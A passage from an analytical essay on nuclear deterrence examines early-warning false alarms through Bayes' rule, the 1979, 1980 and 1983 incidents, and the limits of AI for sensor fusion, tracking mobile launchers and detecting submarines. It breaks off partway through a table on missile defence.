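The Soviet Union's first warning satellites raised a false alarm shortly after entering full service. *Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018) notes that the system was not fully ready. The satellites viewed American missile fields from a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But just after midnight on 26 September 1983, near the autumn equinox, the sun, a satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. Forden, Podvig and Postol think high clouds then reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The computers reported one missile launch and then four more.

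Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had about ten minutes to judge the alarm. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" after it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. He was suspicious of how easily it had passed them, and other operators had seen no missiles. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He reported a malfunction to headquarters, but was sure of it only 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed. He afterwards put the odds that the alarm was real at 50–50.

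The BBC account also says that Soviet protocol called for retaliation, but this claim probably overstates how close the alarm came to causing a war. At the time, Soviet forces planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching, and several higher command centres would have examined the alarm. The Soviet Union later rewrote the software and added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle, so sunlight could not blind both views at once.

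### What an alarm implies

Petrov's 50–50 was an estimate of how likely an attack was, given an alarm. Bayes' rule calculates this probability:

P(attack given alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p, the prior, is the chance of an attack that day, as judged before the alarm sounds. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the system raises an alarm if there is an attack, and f is the chance that it raises one if there is not.

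Suppose that p, the probability of an attack on a given day, is one in a million, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Roughly 1 per cent of alarms (99 out of about 10,099) would therefore be genuine. The table shows how this percentage changes with p and the false-alarm rate.

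| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, one sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Calm, one sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | about 9% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 day in 10,000 | about 99% |
| Calm, two independent sensors that must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100 million | about 99% |
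| Calm, two sensors that share fusion software | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 day in 100,000 | about 9% |

These rates are illustrative, and real false alarms have been far more frequent. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Four of these led to a threat assessment conference, or about one every 137 days. The causes were a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit, the simulated attack, a Soviet training launch and the faulty chip. With a prior of one in a million, only about one in 7,000 threat assessment conferences would involve a real attack, so officers in 1980 had good reason to doubt the warnings on their screens.

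Petrov's argument about the five missiles also fits Bayes' rule. In the crisis case, an alarm means attack 99 per cent of the time. If a real attack had a 1 in 100 chance of opening with so few missiles, and a false alarm had a 1 in 2 chance of showing so few, the probability of attack would fall to about 67 per cent. The same argument would have misled NORAD's crews in 1979, because they expected a real attack to involve about 1,400 missiles, the number their screens showed.

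### Who should supply the prior

A tenfold cut in false alarms raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1 to 9 per cent, while going from calm to crisis raises it from 1 to 99 per cent with no change to the sensors. The chance of attack before the alarm, which depends on the political situation, therefore matters more than any likely improvement in the software. It also determines whether an alarm could trigger a war. In Ellsberg's first example, a leader strikes only if the chance of attack is above 80 per cent. With the sensor in the table, one alarm is enough to cross that threshold if the leader already put the chance of attack that day above about 1 in 2,500.

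Leaders who overestimate the chance of an attack can become almost certain that a false alarm is real. If they put the chance at 1 in 100 when the evidence supports only 1 in 100,000, they will think an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real when the correct figure is about 9 per cent. False alarms may also be more common in a crisis, since frightened governments accept weaker evidence, as Schelling argued. Even if false alarms became ten times as frequent, leaders who started from 1 in 100 would still think an alarm was 91 per cent likely to be real.

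The prior is also the number with the least evidence behind it. No state has suffered a nuclear missile attack in the roughly 24,000 days since the first intercontinental missiles entered service. By a standard statistical rule, this record excludes, with 95 per cent confidence, only daily chances above about 1 in 8,000, so it is consistent with both 1 in 8,000 and one in a million. If the daily chance were 1 in 8,000, 55 per cent of alarms from the sensor in the table would be real attacks, instead of 1 per cent.

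A language model could read intelligence reports and estimate the prior, perhaps more quickly and consistently than officials do. But nobody could check its estimates against past attacks, even if it forecast other events well. Using its estimates might also mean counting some evidence twice. If images of missile trucks leaving their bases raised the model's prior, and the fusion software also treated those images as a sign of attack, the combined figure would be too high. The rival might have moved the trucks because it saw American bombers starting their engines. When journalists asked after the 1980 alarms whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction with Soviet warning crews, a US defence official would not rule it out.

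Warning software would be safer if it reported only how strongly its readings point to an attack. For the sensor in the table, an alarm is 9,900 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. Officials would then have to state and defend their own prior. Hart and Goldwater recommended a similar separation, between the officers who judge whether an attack is under way and those who respond to it. People can start from a bad prior too. As Podvig observed of 1980, if planners assume that the enemy could attack at any minute, that assumption will dominate their checklists and their judgement.

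### How shared software can undo a second sensor

As the table shows, confirming a satellite's alarm with an independent radar helps far more than improving a single sensor tenfold. Even in calm times, an alarm from both would mean a real attack about 99 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that both feeds pass through one AI fusion program, and on one day in 100,000 an error in the program makes both sensors appear to report an attack. The program causes false alarms a tenth as often as either sensor, yet the chance that a joint alarm is real falls to about 9 per cent. In 100 million days, coincidence would produce one joint false alarm and the program would produce 1,000. For that chance to stay at 90 per cent, the program could fail this way only about once in 10 million days, or 27,000 years, and no test could directly demonstrate a rate that low.

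Such an error could arise if, for example, engineers installed a faulty update on both feeds at once or trained the satellite and radar classifiers on the same unrealistic simulations. The 28 or 29 checks in 1983 were less reassuring than the same number of independent checks would have been because, as far as Petrov's account shows, they all concerned the same satellite alert. Sunlight that looked enough like a missile's plume to pass one check was more likely to pass the others.

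The 1980 alarm shows the value of keeping feeds separate. Satellites and some radars sent data directly to Strategic Air Command as well as to NORAD, so officers could see that the sensors did not support NORAD's messages. A single fused display would have prevented that comparison. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the two feeds before alerting the bombers. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Warning crews could use AI models from separate developers, but the models might still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same simulated attacks.

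Even independent errors can coincide with real events. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the false alarms would have been more dangerous if Soviet missile tests had taken place at the same time. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine training area near Japan, and one at first seemed to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have detected real missiles during the false alarm.

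### Would AI have prevented these alarms?

AI could improve warning by recognising more real launches and by rejecting more false alarms. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) mention the argument that more accurate and timely warning would give leaders more time to consider a response. Hart and Goldwater described the difficulty of making sensors sensitive enough to catch every launch without flooding crews with irrelevant reports. A better classifier eases this trade-off, but someone still has to decide how far to use the improvement to catch more launches and how far to use it to reduce false alarms. If commanders used all of it to raise detection from 99 to 99.9 per cent, an alarm in calm times would still be real only 1 per cent of the time.

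AI would probably help most with routine work. Besides the 147 possible threats, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences in those 18 months, because a sensor had detected a physical event or because operators had changed its settings. Software that recognised more of these events would save crews a good deal of effort, but it would also give them less practice at recognising false alarms. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, Chernavskikh and Palayer list loss of skill as one of the risks of military AI.

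AI would have done less for the worst American alarms. In 1980 the sensors worked correctly, but the message equipment failed. NORAD's fixes were a new message format, a display of outgoing warnings and a program that checked each message against the original data, all of which are ordinary rule-based automation. A classifier trained on simulated attacks might well have made the 1979 alarm worse by confidently identifying the simulated attack behind it as a real one.

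The 1983 alarm is the best case for machine learning, because a classifier trained on many examples of sunlight on high clouds could have learned to reject them. But the satellites were new, and the Soviet Union did not yet have those examples. Forden and colleagues say Russia has since built an "enviable database" of such natural phenomena. A new American warning radar in Greenland had a similar problem in October 1960, when it picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Machine learning should help most with mistakes that a sensor has already made many times. The Pentagon's new low-orbit satellites will observe the Earth under conditions that older data may not cover, so they are likely to make unfamiliar errors in their first years of service.

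### Training without a real attack

Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they have to simulate hundreds of missiles rising together while an enemy jams radars and attacks satellites. A simulation contains its designers' assumptions about what the enemy would do, so a classifier could do very well on simulated attacks and still miss a real one that followed a different plan.

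The lack of attacks also makes the software hard to test. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right on every day of the missile age, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether software can detect an attack. Nobody can confirm a 99 per cent detection rate without real attacks. False alarms are easier to count, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that they occur less than once in 100,000 days would take about 300,000 days without one, or more than 800 years. Engineers can speed up testing by replaying old sensor data, but only for the conditions those data contain.

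Confidence scores have the same weakness. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 90 of every 100 alerts scored at 90 per cent turn out to be real. Nobody can check this without real attacks. Training can also make scores misleading. Because attacks are so rare, developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and ordinary days. A score of 99 per cent is then correct only if an attack was as likely as not before the evidence came in. If the prior probability was one in a million, the same evidence implies a chance of only about 1 in 10,000. Engineers can correct the score, but they have to choose a prior probability first.

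### Spoofing and deepfakes

Spoofing means feeding a system false signals that look genuine. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that machine-learning systems are particularly susceptible to attacks that could make them misjudge threats, though their paper mainly concerns conventional military uses. To fool satellites and radars from outside, an attacker would have to imitate both the heat and the radar echo of a moving missile. Inserting false data into the network could be easier, and the 1979 alarm showed that a simulated attack can pass for a real one once it is inside.

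A nuclear rival would have little reason to convince its opponent that an attack was coming, since the opponent might fire. A terrorist group or a third state might want to provoke that response. A rival planning a real attack would gain more from a series of obvious false alarms, which could teach crews to ignore the warnings. Hart and Goldwater raised this concern in 1980, noting that officers had recognised the bad data but might have struggled with a real attack that began with similar confusion.

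Deepfakes are realistic video, audio or images made with AI. They could cause harm without interfering with missile sensors, by changing how likely officials think an attack is before an alarm sounds. If a fake recording of a president ordering an attack persuaded officials that the chance of an attack had risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, an ordinary false alarm that day would seem 91 per cent likely to be real. The Defense Innovation Unit plans fusion software that takes in live video and intelligence reports alongside sensor data, which would expose it to both deepfakes and false sensor data.

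Agahi sees the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to help identify targets, as a non-nuclear example of the danger of unverified intelligence. A strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people. Choosing targets differs from detecting missiles, but in both, faster assessment helps only if someone still checks the information behind it.

### Why missed attacks matter

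Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, both detect the same attack about 98 per cent of the time, so misses roughly double. If an alarm from either sensor were enough, the system would miss only one attack in 10,000 but give a false alarm about every 5,000 days.

A small, random chance of missing an attack barely weakens deterrence. In the earlier example of a state with 400 warheads, about 259 would reach their targets if the state launched on warning, and 97 if it did not. A 1 per cent chance of a miss lowers the average only from 259 to about 258, and an attacker could not count on the miss happening. A miss that the attacker can reproduce is much more serious. If a rival obtained a copy of the warning software and found a flight path or form of jamming that it always misclassified, the rival could expect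 to face only 97 warheads and would have more reason to strike first. Secrecy and frequent changes to the software would make such weaknesses harder to exploit.

How much a gap in warning matters also depends on which weapons can use it. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that Moscow had only ever required its system to detect attacks large enough to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Podvig was not very worried about a gap in radar coverage to the north-east, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were not suited to destroying Russian forces. A gap over the North Atlantic, which opened when a radar in Latvia closed in 1998, was more serious.

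Fear of missing an attack also drives the spiral of false alarms that Schelling described. AI that misses fewer attacks could slow that spiral if leaders trust it and have good reason to.

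## Whether AI can find hidden missiles and submarines

The first link in the retaliation chain is s, the share of an arsenal that survives an attack. For silos, s depends on how strong they are and how accurately the attacker can aim. For mobile launchers and submarines, it depends on how well they stay hidden, which is where AI could matter most.

### Silos and accurate warheads

Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

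A standard formula shows why the change was so large:

P = 1 − 0.5^((L/C)²)

P is the chance that one warhead destroys the silo. L is the distance within which the explosion would destroy it, and C is the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half of all warheads land. If L and C are equal, P is 50 per cent. The formula squares the ratio of L to C, so P rises quickly as accuracy improves. With the same warhead and silo, cutting C to a fifth raises P from 9 to about 90 per cent.

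Suppose warheads fail for unrelated reasons. If each has a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker would need 25 warheads to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying one silo. If each has a 90 per cent chance, two warheads raise it to 99 per cent, and an attacker who fired two at each of 200 silos would expect two silos to survive.

Firing two warheads at one target used to be difficult because the first explosion could destroy the second warhead or throw it off course, a problem called fratricide. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that accuracy eases this problem. When warheads rarely miss, if the first one fails, it is usually because it never arrived or never exploded, so there is no blast to disturb the second.

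Leitenberg (2026) lists several other obstacles to attacking silos, including unreliable missiles, launch on warning and bias in aiming. If the defender launches on warning, the attacker could hit empty silos. Bias is an error that shifts every warhead the same way, and it could come from a mistake in the gravity data for an untested missile route over the Arctic. With such an error, the second warhead would miss for the same reason as the first, so the 99 per cent figure would be too high.

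AI adds little to any of this, but it might help an attacker work out which silos contain missiles. China has about 340 silos. If only 100 were loaded, software that recognised loading activity in satellite images could cut the number of warheads an attacker needs, at two per silo, from 680 to 200. China could respond by loading dummy missiles, or by moving real ones under cover.

### Tracking a mobile launcher

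During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data links have since made such missiles easier to find. An attacker still has to detect a launcher, identify it, track it, and hit it before it has moved too far.

Detection from space relies largely on synthetic aperture radar. The satellite sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes, which gives it the resolution of a much longer antenna. The radar works at night and through cloud. According to pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, commercial radar satellites can distinguish details 25 centimetres across, so a 20-metre missile truck would be about 80 pixels long.

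Like the new low-orbit warning satellites, a radar satellite passes over any one place quickly. The time until the next one passes is called the revisit time. A missile crew that knows the satellites' schedule can drive between passes and hide during them. More satellites shorten the gaps, and Pimpale thinks the United States and China could each have continuous radar coverage by 2030. The United States is also developing satellites that detect moving vehicles.

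Continuous coverage would produce far more images than people could examine, so image recognition is the most obvious use for AI. It faces the same problem as missile warning, which is that real targets are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other large vehicles. A classifier that recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes one ordinary vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher would report 95 launchers and 1,000 false ones. If AI cut the false reports tenfold, about half of the remaining 195 reports would be real. An attacker with warheads to spare might consider that accurate enough to strike.

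The attacker then has to connect one sighting of a missile launcher to the next. In a ten-minute gap, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could reach any point within ten kilometres, where there may be other trucks of the same size. A wrong match leaves the attacker following an ordinary truck instead of the launcher.

The last obstacle is the delay between the final sighting and the explosion. The distance a launcher can cover is proportional to the delay, so the area it could have reached grows with the square of the delay. The table assumes that launchers travel at 60 kilometres an hour and that a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres.

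| Delay | Farthest the launcher could go | Area it could be in | Warheads needed to cover that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | at least 3 |
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | at least 12 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 km² | at least 100 |
| 60 minutes | 60 km | 11,310 km² | at least 400 |

Cutting the delay from 30 minutes to five reduces the area a launcher could be in by a factor of 36. An attack on 100 launchers would then need about 300 warheads instead of 10,000, which is more than any state has. The gain would usually be smaller in practice because heavy trucks need roads. If a launcher is on a single road with no turnings, the same cut shortens the stretch to be searched only sixfold, from 60 kilometres to ten.

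AI can shorten only part of the delay between spotting a target and hitting it. If analysts and commanders take 30 minutes and the missile flies for another 30, software that reduced the first step to one minute would cut the area the target could have reached to about a quarter. If the missile came from a nearby submarine and flew for only ten minutes, the same software would cut that area to about a thirteenth. Fast analysis is therefore most useful to an attacker whose weapons are already close. The attacker could also send new coordinates to a weapon in flight, or keep armed drones overhead, but the drones would have to survive the defender's aircraft and missiles.

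The political scientist Michael Horowitz doubts that all this would work in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he points out that the attacker would have to track launchers across a large country simultaneously, pass their positions to the weapons and strike before the launchers moved, while the defender tried to hide them. Even with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the attacker would miss five on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.6 per cent.

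### Decoys, tunnels and garrisons

The defender can disrupt each of the four steps. Netting that absorbs or scatters radar makes a parked launcher harder to detect. A tunnel hides a launcher completely and interrupts tracking, because the attacker cannot know when or by which exit it will leave. Moving the launcher after each satellite pass makes the last sighting out of date.

Defenders can use decoys to make launchers harder to identify. In the earlier example, the improved classifier flagged 195 vehicles, of which 95 were real launchers. If the defender adds 300 decoys that look identical to launchers, the classifier flags about 480 vehicles, and only about one in five is real. Better image recognition does not help if the images are the same. The attacker would have to compare other evidence, such as heat, radio signals or the behaviour of escort vehicles, and the defender would have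 to fake those too. A convincing decoy might then need its own engine, radio and convoy, though it would still be cheaper than a missile.

Jamming can disrupt the radar itself by drowning its echoes in noise or adding false targets to its image. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites Chinese research on inserting false scenes into satellite radar images. Inserting false scenes requires very accurate knowledge of the satellite's position, and Stefanick does not consider it straightforward. Noise is simpler, but it draws attention to the place being protected.

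These defences matter only once the launchers have left base. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where an attacker doesn't need to track them. If Kristensen and Korda's estimate is right, most Chinese launchers may also have no warheads on board. A state that plans to disperse its launchers in a crisis therefore depends on warning, as does a state that plans to launch on warning.

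AI could make it more dangerous to disperse mobile missile launchers. A rival that watched the garrison gates continuously would know within minutes that launchers were leaving, and might feel it had to strike before they spread out, even though the defender was moving them only to keep them safe. Keeping some launchers on patrol at all times would reduce this pressure, but it would also use more fuel, wear out trucks and create more chances for accidents with nuclear weapons.

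### Listening for submarines

A submarine is slower than a truck, so its safety depends mostly on the attacker not knowing its recent position. At ten kilometres an hour, it moves only five kilometres in half an hour. According to the blog post, a one-megaton depth charge has a lethal range of 2.25 miles (3.6 kilometres), so a couple of them could nearly cover the area the submarine could have reached in that time.

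Passive sonar detects submarines by the noise of their machinery and propellers. Stefanick quotes a Chinese study of how far away American listening systems could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage near Okinawa about 250 kilometres wide.

| Listening system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

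A missile submarine on patrol does not need to move fast, so the figures for slow submarines matter more. The quietest submarines are even harder to hear. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

Passive sonar also mainly gives a target's direction. To work out the distance, a pursuer has to change course and compare bearings, which usually means moving faster than the target without becoming loud enough to be heard. American submarines could do this against noisy Soviet ones. Lieber and Press say that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

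Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. In the shallow Yellow Sea, a higher-frequency sonar may have a range of only 3.5 to 5 kilometres. The submarine can generally hear the pulse from well beyond the range at which the sonar can detect it, and turn away. In a multistatic system, the receivers are separate from the transmitter and stay silent, so the submarine may know that someone is searching but not where the receivers are. In *Fighting into the Bastions*, Clark and Walton (2023) expect better long-range sonar to force American submarines to rely more on jamming and deception, as aircraft do against radar.

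Active sonar suits a navy that is searching its own waters and does not need to hide. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in bastions, which are home waters protected by aircraft, ships and seabed sensors. American missile submarines disperse across tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Cote (2019) writes that undersea geography determines, to some degree, how well navies can hide submarines or find them.

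### Looking for wakes, shadows and magnetic fields

A moving submarine disturbs the water, and satellite radar might detect the disturbance if it reaches the surface. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection falls sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. He found no evidence that radar satellites could reliably track missile submarines in the open ocean. The method is more promising in the shallow bastions, but it might help the defender more there, because an attack submarine hunting in them may have to move fast.

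Lidar, which measures reflected laser pulses, can detect an object underwater if the water is clear enough. Stefanick estimates that a satellite passing over a submarine would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit it with three. If each pulse carried one joule, the laser would have to emit about two kilowatts, a fifth of the power of the weakest laser weapons. Any other object ten metres across would produce a false contact.

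Clouds block lidar, and they cover between 50 and 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. An attacker could choose a clear day, as pimpale points out, but it would need clear skies over every submarine. If each of five submarines were independently under cloud 65 per cent of the time, all five would be under clear skies on about two days a year. Even then, present technology could detect them only within about 200 metres of the surface.

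Magnetic sensors detect the distortion that a submarine's large steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Ordinary sensors have a range of about one kilometre. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting the same submarine at six kilometres, the range some people claim for quantum sensors, requires 216 times the sensitivity. A sensor that sensitive would also pick up more decoys and natural variations in the field.

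In April 2025, Chinese researchers published a test of a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that using it to track submarines would take a huge network of sensors in places such as the Taiwan Strait. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* also concludes that quantum sensors will not make submarines vulnerable enough to threaten deterrence. The magnetometer is an advance in local detection, but it does not help operators decide which part of the ocean to search.

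### Underwater drones

Underwater drones could bring short-range sensors closer to submarines. They are cheaper than crewed submarines and can go where a navy would not risk a crew. Their main limits are power and communication.

Stefanick cites a Chinese study of how far a large American drone could travel with an improved energy source. At 19 kilometres an hour, it would cover 560 kilometres in a little over a day. At about half that speed, it would cover 2,780 kilometres in 12 or 13 days, but a missile submarine can stay on patrol for months. Diesel engines give drones more range but make them easier to hear.

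China is building much bigger underwater drones. Horowitz reports that in autumn 2025 it was testing two designs in the South China Sea, each about 40 metres long, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. If that range is accurate, endurance may soon stop being the main obstacle, at least for drones of that size.

Communication is harder to fix, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater and sound reveals the sender's position. For one drone to hand over the pursuit to another, a replacement must be within signalling range wherever the submarine goes. Stefanick assumes a range of ten kilometres and a patrol area of ten million square kilometres. Placing one drone every ten kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus others in transit or under repair. He considers ten kilometres generous, because a signal that travels that far would probably not be secret. A range of two kilometres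 would require 2.5 million drones.

China's "Transparent Ocean" programme is meant to get round the communication problem near China's coast. Horowitz describes five layers: seabed sensors joined by cables, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain", to combine the data. Much of the system is still being researched or prototyped. Horowitz thinks the difficulty of communicating underwater makes a fully transparent ocean unlikely, but sees a growing threat to American submarines in the waters near China. Those are mostly attack submarines, and American missile submarines can hide in the rest of the Pacific and in the Atlantic.

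### What better software can and cannot do

AI can search long sonar recordings for patterns that a tired operator would miss, and learn to tell a submarine from a trawler. It can also use ocean data and past contacts to plan where to look next, and combine reports from many sensors. A US Navy research programme called Task Force Ocean tried to train software to outperform people at tracking. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) reported that Australia, Britain and the United States are also interested in AI for sonar through their AUKUS defence pact.

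*Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, lidar, advanced acoustic sensors and AI. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar signals promised a real improvement in detecting missile submarines. Sanchez called the likely gain evolutionary and a threat to the submarines in the coming decades "highly unlikely". In a summary for an MIT seminar, Sanchez explained that quantum and acoustic sensors do not address the present technical limits, while lidar and satellites would need implausibly large advances. The study used unclassified results, so it cannot rule out secret progress.

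The gain is likely to be modest, partly because the ocean varies more than algorithms are likely to improve. Sound power is measured in decibels, and every ten decibels is a tenfold change. Doubling the range of a passive sonar takes an improvement of roughly three to six decibels, depending on how the sound spreads. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, small changes in direction can change how much sound is lost by 20 to 30 decibels. Background noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, has been rising by about ten decibels a decade as shipping increases. At that rate, six years of added noise would cancel a six-decibel improvement in the software.

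Published neural networks for sonar still do worse as the signal weakens, according to Stefanick, and the best results come from combining them with models of ocean physics. Detection is also limited by false contacts. A tracking program joins successive contacts into a path, and too many false contacts lead it to produce false paths that look as real as the true one. Above a certain density of false contacts, some tracking programs fail even with unlimited computing power.

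The defender can use the same software as the hunter and usually has better data to train it on. A fixed sensor in a bastion records the same stretch of water for years, and the defending navy knows which of its own vessels were there. The defender can also feed the hunter false data. Russia's Surrogat, an underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, is designed to imitate a submarine. Generative AI could make such imitations more varied, though playing a recording of a real submarine through a loudspeaker may already work well enough.

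Time also favours the defender, because a hunter searching a bastion is moving among sensors that may find it first. If the hunter finds its target at rate a, and the sensors find the hunter at rate b, the chance that the hunter is found first is b/(a + b). If the sensors' rate is three times the hunter's, this chance is 75 per cent. AI that improved both rates by the same factor would leave it unchanged.

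### Finding every submarine at once

Stefanick models an American search for five Chinese or Russian missile submarines, each in its own patrol area of 600,000 square kilometres. Two attack submarines search each area at ten kilometres an hour. They detect anything within ten kilometres, never raise a false alarm and meet no resistance. If the missile submarines kept still, the attack submarines would cover every area in 63 days. Because the missile submarines move, some enter water that has already been searched. The chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent within 60 days and 77 per cent within 180 days.

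These assumptions favour the hunters, and ten attack submarines are a fifth of the 50 that the US Navy had in 2022. In these figures, a submarine counts as found if the hunters detected it at any time. To destroy all five at the same time, the hunters would have to keep tracking the first while looking for the last.

If AI doubled the detection range in this example, the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise, by the same method, from about 10 to about 45 per cent. An incremental improvement in sonar could therefore make a large difference to a long search. Most of the gain would disappear if decoys wasted the hunters' time, or if the missile submarines had sensors good enough to avoid the hunters.

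Even with excellent tracking, an attacker is less likely to hold every submarine in a fleet than any one of them, where holding a submarine means knowing its position well enough to sink it at the chosen moment. If h is the chance of holding any one submarine, and the chances are independent, the probability of holding all n submarines is h to the power n.

| Chance of holding each submarine | One at sea | Five at sea | Ten at sea |
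|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of holding each of ten submarines has only a 35 per cent chance of holding all ten. On average one would escape, and a single submarine could deliver about 32 warheads, as in the earlier British example. To have a 90 per cent chance of holding all ten, the attacker would need a 99 per cent chance of holding each one.

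An attacker would need to track every missile submarine at sea, which protects large fleets much better than small ones. Britain normally has one at sea. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of tracking it would have an 81 per cent chance of tracking both if Britain sent out a second, assuming the two chances are independent.

The chances of tracking each submarine may not be independent. A flaw that made every submarine of one class noisy could expose the whole fleet, and the attacker's chance of tracking all ten might then be close to 90 per cent. But if one data link or one AI system tracked all ten, a single fault could lose them all. An attacker who relied on such a system would succeed completely more often, but would face the entire fleet when the system failed.

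The most practical way to keep track of submarines is to follow each one from port, which avoids having to search for it at sea. Satellites can see submarines at the dock, and AI could help predict when they will leave. Navies respond by "delousing", or sweeping the water behind a departing submarine for anyone following. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the US Navy could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began.

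### Could cheap sensing overcome these limits?

Critics of Lieber and Press's article concentrated on submarines. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that the article gave no technically valid basis for thinking that the American submarine force was becoming vulnerable. The physicist Alvin Saperstein wrote in a letter that, given the known laws of physics, the submarines would survive to retaliate with devastating force. Neither objection shows that China's submarines would survive, since China has fewer of them and they have less room to hide.

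The case for taking the threat more seriously is mainly about cost and speed. Pimpale accepts that no single sensor will make the ocean transparent, but argues that a state with a large lead in AI could combine several. Much of the work is signal processing, sensor fusion and drone control, which AI could speed up. On this view, a working network might take two to four years, while a quieter class of submarine would take at least five to seven. Pimpale's biggest doubt is whether factories could produce enough sensors.

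Lower costs would weaken some of the objections. Stefanick's 100,000 drones would cost $100 billion at $1 million each, but $10 billion at $100,000 each, less than a third of what the Pentagon plans to spend on its low-orbit warning satellites through 2029. Horowitz says the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons improved faster than most experts expected.

But lower prices would not let drones signal any farther without being heard, or let lasers shine through cloud. The defender can also respond without building a new submarine. It can add decoys and jammers, keep its submarines deeper or change their patrols, all of which take less time than building a fleet of 100,000 drones. To get ahead of these measures, the attacker would have to build its network in secret. Pimpale suggests hiding radar functions in commercial internet satellites, but secrecy would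 rule out much of the testing that an attacker would want before risking its cities on the network.

Longer-term forecasts differ. A panel at the Australian National University concluded in 2020 that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s, according to the blog post *Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines*. Submarines now under construction should still be in service then. Stefanick expects American missile submarines to remain essentially invulnerable at sea for 20 years and beyond. His analysis has the advantage of examining both each sensor and the network needed to support it.

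On present evidence, AI threatens mobile launchers more than it threatens submarines. Space-based radar already works on land, and image recognition and faster data links address two of the attacker's bottlenecks. Submarines in shallow or enclosed seas are at more risk than those in the open ocean, though their own side's sensors help protect them.

China's navy seems less confident about its own fleet. Horowitz says the navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as already highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance. This would give China's leaders a reason to build more silos and prepare to launch on warning.

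## How missile defence works, how ready it is and what AI adds

The last link in the retaliation chain is q, the share of warheads that get past the defences. American defences try to lower q mainly with interceptors, rockets that each carry a kill vehicle. This is a small craft with its own sensor and thrusters that steers into the target's path and destroys it by colliding with it.

### Three chances to stop a missile

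The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) considers how the United States might stop an intercontinental missile from North Korea. The United States would have three chances to intercept it.

| Phase | Length | Target | American system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3–5 minutes | The whole missile, with its motors burning | None yet | Getting there in time |
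| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | A warhead coasting through space | Ground-based Midcourse Defense | Telling the warhead from decoys |
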